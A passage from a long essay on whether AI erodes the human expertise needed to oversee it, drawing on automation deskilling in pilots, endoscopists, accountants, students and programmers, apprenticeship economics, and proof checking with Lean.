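Even a few departures could matter if the people leaving are the ones oversight most needs. Those with the best alternatives can leave most easily, and AI companies recruit some very good mathematicians. Alpöge was working at Anthropic when he proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist, left his university for the start-up Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts that two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono angered an audience of about 150 people at Berkeley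 by telling them they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist". These cases don't show how often mathematicians leave. Nor are these people lost to oversight, since some of them now work much closer to the systems that need it.

The bigger loss may be a less visible group, the students who avoid AI in order to learn. One doctoral student avoided it because they thought relying on it at this stage would damage their ability to solve problems. They had noticed that students who used it had more publications, and feared those students would look better to employers. If hiring committees keep counting papers, they will tend to reject people who chose to learn more slowly without AI, and those people may be better than most at noticing errors in an AI's arguments.

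Money could also affect who stays. Among the respondents who used a paid AI subscription, 62% paid for it themselves. According to DeepTech, about 17% of the whole sample had the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, which costs $2,400 a year out of a student's stipend. One respondent feared that the job market would become a struggle between people who could afford the strongest models and people who couldn't. That would select for wealth, which has no obvious connection with skill at oversight.

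Whether people leave mathematics also depends on their alternatives. One respondent said they could no longer make the case for a mathematics degree to a high school student, except that they couldn't think of another degree that was safer from AI. If AI makes finance and software engineering less attractive too, people who would otherwise have left mathematics may stay for lack of a better option.

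### What can be told apart

Of the three causes, a shortage of jobs and places is the easiest to identify. Universities record applications and admissions, and so far admissions have fallen while applications from Americans have not. Radiology suggests that people keep entering a field if the jobs remain, even after years of warnings. The only evidence for the effect of less enjoyable work comes from comments, such as the one from the person who could compete using AI but might rather leave.

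The effect of lost credit is the hardest to isolate, because credit largely decides who gets jobs in mathematics. The history of foliations is the best evidence that losing credit can drive people away by itself, but those mathematicians moved to other parts of the profession. No earlier case shows whether mathematicians would leave the profession if AI were strong in every part of it.

The current admissions round will provide a better test if departments publish the figures. A funding cut affects all of a department's applicants, but lost credit should deter applicants most in the areas where AI has solved the largest number of prestigious problems. If applicants in 2027 avoid combinatorics but still want to study category theory in the same departments, on the same stipends, lost credit is a likely cause, although some may expect combinatorics to be duller. If applications fall equally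 in both areas, or stay steady while the number of places falls, funding is probably the cause.

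## How trained professionals lose skill under automation

If the argument from skill is right, mathematicians who already have permanent posts may lose skill as they hand more of their work to AI. Filling every doctoral place in 2027 would not prevent this. AI has been solving famous problems for less than a year, which is too short a time to look for such a decline in mathematics, but pilots, doctors and accountants handed over parts of their work earlier.

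### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might have this effect. She considered the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has four steps.

1. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. They leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
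3. People who only watch get little practice, so their skills fade.
4. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill than the routine work did.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After years of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. He also takes over when something is already wrong, and can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because of the fault or because of his own corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before they took control to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

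Monitoring an automated system is difficult even for people whose skills are intact. Nobody can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, operators can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

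The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have learned those skills, which is missed skill formation. Deskilling, the loss described in the third step, is the part of her argument that researchers can test most directly.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

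On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, causing false readings for about a minute, and the autopilot had disconnected. According to the 2012 report by the French accident investigators, the BEA, the crew never carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

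The crash of flight 447 fits most of Bainbridge's argument well. The crew had to take over a rare and difficult problem from the automation after spending most of the flight watching it. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. They couldn't have lost a skill they had never learned, so the crash is weak evidence of deskilling.

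In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with automated navigation. They flew some stretches with the automation and others by hand. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail.

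The pilots made few serious errors when flying by hand, apart from some lapses in holding their speed, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation normally does, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had gone wrong.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a serious error |
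|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Staying clear of a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

The airspeed failure resembled the one on flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 checked other instruments. But 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and only five responded to the first warning by adding power.

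These results can't prove that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. The simulated flight was also harder than a real one, because the researchers had told the co-pilot not to point out problems. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did test the same pilots twice, first when they had trained to proficiency and again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan instruments and work the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

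Airline pilots don't stop flying for four months, and in principle they could keep these mental skills fresh by following what the automation does. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Years of inattention may have eroded their skills, or some pilots may be less attentive than others and would have made more errors whatever decade they flew in.

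### Colonoscopies without AI

Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the clinics used it only on some days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

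The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also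 questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, since the doctors might only have changed their habits.

Detection fell in all four clinics, and it fell most in the two with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that chance explains these larger falls, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But chance alone would have tended to raise detection in the two clinics with low rates.

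The results with the AI switched on are harder to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than without AI in the same months but less than before AI was introduced, though the decrease from the earlier rate could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already got worse. A heavier workload or a change in the kind of patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI after its introduction.

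The growths the doctors missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they used AI, but after they stopped, their results, adjusted for the kinds of patients they saw, were no different from before.

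This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The study also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in finding the smallest growths, which could be where the Polish doctors slipped. The two studies measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, in which case it would look more like a habit than a lost skill.

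A third study found no decline among doctors who went on using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at one centre where half of the rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The doctors might have improved more if they had not used AI, since three years is long enough to learn from experience.

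The evidence that AI deskills doctors is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, described it as "hypothesis-generating" in a published exchange of letters and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Lost skill and misplaced trust

An expert who approves an AI's mistake may have lost the skill to notice it, or she may still have the skill but trust the machine anyway, which is called automation bias. Testing her without the machine shows which explanation is right. If she does as well alone as she used to, she still has the skill and the problem is automation bias.

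In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

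A single experiment is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so deskilling can't explain these results. Experience offered some protection from bad suggestions, although the most experienced group had only five members. If experience also protects people elsewhere, deskilling will make automation bias worse, because people with less skill have less reason to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

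Expecting help can also make people try less hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking the polyps. This might explain how the Polish doctors could get worse within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth and searched less actively even when it was off.

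Automation bias and skill loss also need different remedies. A hospital can reduce automation bias by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the machine's. This wouldn't restore skill they had already lost, but doing it every day might help them keep the skill they have.

### An accounting firm without its software

The loss of skill was much clearer at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, software had done the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose recorded value falls each year. The work is complicated because the country's tax and accounting rules treat this decline differently, and small mismatches can build up for years before anyone notices. Then the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems.

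Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues happened to be interviewing the firm's staff about automation at the time (*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023). Three experienced accountants told them that they were struggling to do the work by hand. The firm's accountants had to relearn it laboriously on the job. One of those affected said that when a task is automated, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

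Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which software that works well makes people complacent. They stop following what it does, stop maintaining their own knowledge and check its output less carefully. Their skills then fade, which makes them depend on the software even more. They and their managers may not notice, because the work still gets done.

The study relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, only some of whom did this kind of accounting. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so we can't tell how much skill they lost. Still, their need to relearn the work is hard to explain unless they had lost some. The case also shows that a firm can discover such a loss late, even though its accountants were responsible throughout for checking the output, which is a form of oversight.

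The firm may still have benefited overall from the software. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered automated software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Seven years of faster work might well be worth a difficult period of relearning, if nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime and someone can still teach the skill.

### Making people practise

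Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Aviation has gone furthest in requiring such practice. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots may still fly in good weather without passengers after almost two years of not flying, but lose the right to fly on instruments alone after six months of inactivity. Instrument flying has the shorter limit because it relies more on the mental skills that fade fastest.

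After a regional airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration strengthened its rules for airlines in 2013. By 2019, airlines had to train pilots in a simulator to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings.

Regulators can enforce such rules because pilots need a licence to work. A simulator can reproduce the same emergency for everyone, an examiner can see within minutes whether the pilot has handled it, and the airline can't legally schedule a pilot who hasn't completed the training. Hand-flying on ordinary flights is harder to police. The FAA encouraged airlines to allow more of it, but in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had little ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

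Required practice can also be the wrong kind. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The airlines may have been rehearsing the same few familiar failures. (The study predates the 2019 deadline, so it can't show whether the newer training works better.) Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses.

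Medicine has no equivalent rule for AI. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. They don't think every loss is harmful, since doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. Keeping separate records would take little extra work for clinics that already track detection rates. Practice without AI might not be enough, though. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so if their decline was real, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

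Go professionals are a more encouraging example, because they improved after programs overtook them. No regulator had to make them practise, since their income and reputation depended on how well they played without a program's help.

### How far this applies to researchers

The skills that faded in pilots resemble a researcher's skills more than the ones that lasted do. A mathematician reading a machine's proof has to keep track of a long argument, remember which conditions apply and work out where an error comes from. The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong but often failed to deal with it. An out-of-practice mathematician might similarly feel uneasy about a proof but be unable to find the bad step. This is only an analogy, and it may not hold, because following a navigation chart is a much narrower task than understanding a field of mathematics, and broad understanding may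 last longer.

Researchers also have more time than pilots. The crew of flight 447 had a few minutes, while a mathematician can put a proof aside, reread a textbook and ask a colleague. The accountants' experience suggests that people can relearn a skill if the work can wait. That is less reassuring for an engineer supervising an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

Most of these studies measured how well people did a job themselves, not how well they oversaw a machine doing it. A mathematician might become slower at finding proofs but remain just as good at judging them. The simulated instrument failures come closest to a test of oversight, and they were among the tasks on which pilots did worst.

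Researchers have no licence to lose, and no examiner checks what they can do unaided. Many have stayed in practice because they could earn credit only by solving problems themselves. If AI removes that reward, it also removes an everyday reason to practise, so skill can decline even among people who never think of leaving research. Oral examinations for students and job applicants would restore some of the pressure to practise, but a professor with a permanent post may not face another one for 30 years.

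The matter would be easier to settle if someone measured these skills now. Nobody can say how much skill the pilots and accountants lost, because neither group had taken a comparable test before they came to rely on machines. A mathematics department could ask its staff this year to find planted errors in a set of proofs without AI, then repeat the exercise in 2028 with new proofs of similar difficulty.

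## How trainees fail to gain skill when machines do the practice work

A trainee who lets a machine do her practice work may never gain the skill, and this is harder to notice than the loss of skill among the pilots and accountants. A department can test its professors twice and see whether their scores have fallen, but a student who never learned to find the gap in a proof has no earlier score to compare with. To notice what she missed, someone has to compare her with similar students who learned without AI, and such students are becoming rare.

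If AI has improved her written work, the work won't reveal the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. Some medical researchers call the failure to gain skill never-skilling. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* warned about it but acknowledged having no direct evidence from medical training.

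A trainee can lose practice because she hands the work to a machine herself, or because the expert she works for does.

### Skipping the effort that teaches

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group's chatbot used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

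| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | about the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot was helping students learn. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. The hints prevented the harm, but students who received them learned no more than those with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice marks.

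Experienced adults can also learn less about something new when AI does the practice work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before, for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete code for both tasks. In a quiz on Trio immediately afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, as The Next Web reports.

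The AI users weren't significantly faster, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. This is worrying because people who oversee AI-written code need to find its errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted most of the AI users by how they used the assistant.

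| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
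| Got code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. The four who repeatedly asked AI for fixes took the longest and learned the least, so time spent on a task is a poor guide to how much someone learns.

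Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study Trio. Employees with deadlines are often in the same position. The quiz also came too soon to show what participants would remember a month later.

### What makes a tutor useful

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 produced very different results. The table shows three of these results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

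| Setting | How students used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools | Teachers built lessons around it | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Students could consult it while practising | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed their own tools | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, in which teachers introduced each topic, had students work on it in pairs with the Gemini model, and then led a discussion. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Google makes Gemini, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more.

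The tutor in Tennessee also withheld answers, but most students rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that the median student wrote to it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students gained about as much as they do from the same practice software without AI, so the tutor may have contributed nothing.

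In a fourth trial, Jing Liu and colleagues found that students at a US university did worse when their courses included an AI tutor (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, 2026).

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) think the difference is who designs the tool. They let instructors build whatever they thought would help their own students, such as practice partners or simulated clients to interview. They measured learning with supervised exams taken without AI, and found a benefit. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had found harm in the Turkish experiment.

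Most of these instructions made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. This may have mattered more than who designed the tool, but the trial was too small to compare designs. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) also found a benefit in an experiment with 334 university students, who kept up their own reading.

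The results suggest that trainees learn from AI when they still have to do the steps they will later need to do alone. A tutor that withholds answers leaves those steps to the trainee, but this doesn't help if she clicks past it. The doctoral student with the conjecture could ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar definition without losing anything, because mathematicians have always asked colleagues to do that. If she asks it why her proof fails, she may fix the proof sooner but miss the practice in finding errors.

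### When experts stop needing trainees

A trainee who wants to practice may not be given the work. Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgical training in American hospitals for *Shadow Learning* (2019). In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a resident (a doctor training in a speciality) holds back tissue, then closes wounds, and takes over more of the operation as her skill grows. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at a console can control the camera and all the instruments. The resident mostly watches, because letting her take over makes the operation slower and riskier.

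Beane found that only a minority of residents became competent at robotic surgery, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, spent long hours on simulators and recordings, and operated near the limits of their ability with little supervision. The robot made no decisions, so this problem arises even without AI, whenever a machine lets an expert do alone what used to take two people.

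AI can also separate trainees from experts when the trainees are the ones using it. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts described junior software developers asking AI, instead of senior colleagues, how to write code. They still asked seniors about business rules and the overall design of a system. Using AI this way saves everyone time, and the remaining conversations may be more useful. But a senior developer who no longer hears the simple questions has less chance to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

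An employer can go further and hire fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) followed about 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

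Other causes could explain part of this. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and software job postings were falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive for American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, since higher interest rates affect the whole firm. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, and may cut most in the departments that grew fastest, which in many firms were also the most exposed to AI.

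The timing is hard to explain by AI alone, because the models of early 2023 could replace few junior programmers. This matters less for the argument about skill, because people who don't get a first job miss the practice that comes with it, whatever caused the fall. The cause does affect whether the jobs return, because cheaper borrowing could bring back jobs lost to high interest rates, but probably not jobs that AI has taken over.

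### Who pays for training

Employers might stop training beginners even though they will need experienced people in ten years. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo explained why with a model they published in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017) and later applied to AI. In the model, an expert can teach a trainee enough to produce X a year more than she needs to live on. She has no savings, can't borrow, and is free to leave with whatever she has learned, so the expert can recover the cost of teaching only from the work she does while learning. He therefore teaches her slowly and keeps what she produces until her training ends after T years.

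How slowly he teaches depends on r, the annual rate at which both of them discount future income.

1. If she leaves at time t, when she can produce x a year, her future income is worth x/r. (For simplicity, careers last forever.)
2. If she stays to the end, she will then earn X a year. At time t, that prospect is worth (X/r)e^(−r(T−t)).
3. The expert wants her to be as productive as possible without making it worth her while to leave, so he keeps the two equal. This gives x = Xe^(−r(T−t)).
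4. Discounted back to the start, her output in each year is worth Xe^(−rT), so over T years he collects TXe^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, and he then collects X/(re).

Full training would be worth X/r if the employer could provide it on the first day. He collects only 1/e of that value, about 37%, so he won't train anyone if teaching costs more than that. The trainee pays for training by working for less than she produces, but she can't pay enough to fund all worthwhile training. Other employers can hire her afterwards without having paid for any of it.

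Suppose X is $200,000 and r is 10%. Training then takes ten years, and the expert collects about $736,000. If teaching costs him $500,000, he will do it.

If an AI system could do the first $100,000 of that work almost for free, nobody would pay the trainee for it, so X would fall to $100,000. Training her would still be worth $1 million, twice what it costs, but the expert would collect only $368,000 and so wouldn't train her. If AI also made a fully trained person $100,000 a year more productive, X would return to $200,000 and the training would go ahead. AI can therefore end apprenticeships or make them more attractive, depending on whether it does more to replace beginners' work or to raise the value of full expertise.

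The result depends on the assumption that the trainee can't pay in advance or promise to stay. If she could borrow $500,000 against her future income, she could pay the expert to teach her, and both would be better off. Medical students already borrow large sums for their training. A firm could also pay for training in return for a commitment to work there for several years, although courts may not enforce that commitment. The model also assumes that experts care only about money, which isn't true of many of them.

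### The problems advisers give to students

Research supervisors do get something from their students' work. An adviser might need a small result for a larger project that he could prove himself in 20 hours. If he gives it to a first-year student and meets her for an hour a week over three months, he spends about 12 hours. He saves eight hours and she learns how to do research. If an AI can prove it and he needs only an hour to check the proof, giving it to her costs him 11 hours instead. (The numbers are invented, and a struggling student would take more of his time.)

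The model fits laboratory sciences better than pure mathematics. A biologist's grant pays students to run experiments that the laboratory needs, and their results go into the biologist's papers. A mathematician often gives a student a problem he could have solved faster himself, and may not put his own name on the paper. Since he doesn't take on students for their labour, he has less reason to stop when AI can do the same work for less money. The administrators who fund his students may care more than he does about what the students produce.

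A student can still learn from a problem after AI has solved it, as long as she doesn't look up the solution, just as undergraduates learn by proving theorems that are centuries old. But the time she and her adviser spend on it no longer produces a first publication for her or a result he needs.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) recommends that new researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can perform and judge them independently. Senior colleagues would decide when a student was ready to rely on AI more. Institutions would reward supervisors for this mentoring even if it reduced their publications, which would remove supervisors' main reason to give small problems to a machine.

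It may be hard to get students to follow such a rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did, and the researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record people's screens. Those participants were paid and had no stake in learning. A doctoral student has more reason to follow the rule, since she wants to become a mathematician, but she also competes for jobs with students who ignore it.

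Advisers can't watch students' screens for five years, but they could ask a student to explain at the blackboard why the obvious approach fails, which is difficult for someone who has never tried it. This takes about as long as an ordinary meeting. However, the adviser has to know the problem well enough to ask good questions, and he may not if an AI solved it for him.

### Whether AI could train experts faster

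AI might replace the lost practice with something better. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Greg Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard students took one physics lesson in a well-taught class and another from an AI tutor. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, judging by a test immediately afterwards. KQED reports that the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. AI tutoring is also far cheaper. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

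Faster training could make up for a large loss of funded places. A department that can fund 40 doctoral students at a time produces eight graduates a year if a doctorate takes five years and nobody drops out. If students spend two of those years mostly learning existing mathematics, and AI tutors halve that time, a doctorate takes four years. The department could then lose eight of its 40 places and still produce as many graduates each year.

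Cheaper teaching would also change the expert's decision in Garicano and Rayo's model. With AI doing the first $100,000 of work, he could collect only $368,000 from a trainee, so he refused to spend $500,000 teaching her. If AI tutors cut his teaching cost to $350,000, he would take her on again. She might not need him for skills that AI could teach her, though she would still need a way to support herself.

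Students on research degrees may be unusually likely to benefit. The Tennessee students were in remedial classes and rarely sought help, whereas doctoral students have chosen to spend years on their subject. The larger gains among stronger students in Sierra Leone also suggest this, although 13-year-olds who are good at fractions differ greatly from doctoral students.

But the evidence covers only part of what experts learn. These trials all tested students on established material over a few months or less, except in Tennessee, where the gains were small. None followed students into independent research. Heidari and Mohseni cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that science includes skills nobody can fully write down, which new researchers learn from people who have them. One such skill is knowing when to give up on an approach. A tutor can set practice problems in which the obvious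 approach fails, but it may take a year of work on a real problem to find out whether giving up was right.

AI tutors make it easier to learn a skill, but the same systems can often perform it, which weakens the reason to learn it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which people acquire less knowledge of their own because AI reduces the reward for having it, until society lacks the human knowledge it needs for deeper progress. Better teaching counteracts this only if people still want to learn. A doctoral student who could learn to find errors in proofs in one year instead of three will still want to know whether anyone will employ her to do it.

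## What kinds of expertise overseeing AI requires

Employers have a reason to hire her for that if premise 4 is true and overseeing AI requires people with a researcher's training. The arguments from credit and from skill both depend on this premise.

Oversight consists of several tasks, and the premise that it needs human experts may hold for only some of them. Someone has to state what the AI should do, check its results, notice if it misbehaves while producing them, and decide what to do next. A hospital manager who can't read scans can decide to stop using an AI system that reads them, but she can't tell which of its readings are wrong.

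### Discussing a field without working in it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability only to discuss it competently. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, which he began studying as a sociologist in the 1970s. In one test, he and a physicist from the field gave written answers to the same seven questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

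Someone like Collins could probably do much of an overseer's job. He could say which results would matter, question an AI about a weak point, and follow a dispute between specialists over whether the AI had made a mistake. But he couldn't redo a difficult analysis to check the result.

He also acquired his expertise through years of conversation with working physicists. If nobody did the physics, his successor would have to learn it from AI systems, and would then be judging those systems using knowledge that came from them. So some contributory experts have to remain even if most overseers need only interactional expertise. This still requires fewer experts than premise 4 seems to, because a small community of researchers could teach a much larger number of overseers.

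### Checking an answer one could not have found

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find by hand which two primes multiply to 1,022,117, but only a minute to confirm that 1,009 × 1,013 is right. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also easy to check. The counterexample is a map, and a person with algebra software can confirm that it meets the conjecture's condition and that it sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

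Most proofs are harder to check than this, but a computer can check each step of a formal proof. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked users of Lean to verify one of his theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin finished verifying it in July 2022. According to slides from the Lean (2026) project, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

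People with far less training can use the same tool. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes his attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer for a number theory journal thought the proof was very unlikely to be right. The reviewer didn't look for the error, but advised Fukui, who had never written any Lean, to formalise the proof with the help of AI coding agents.

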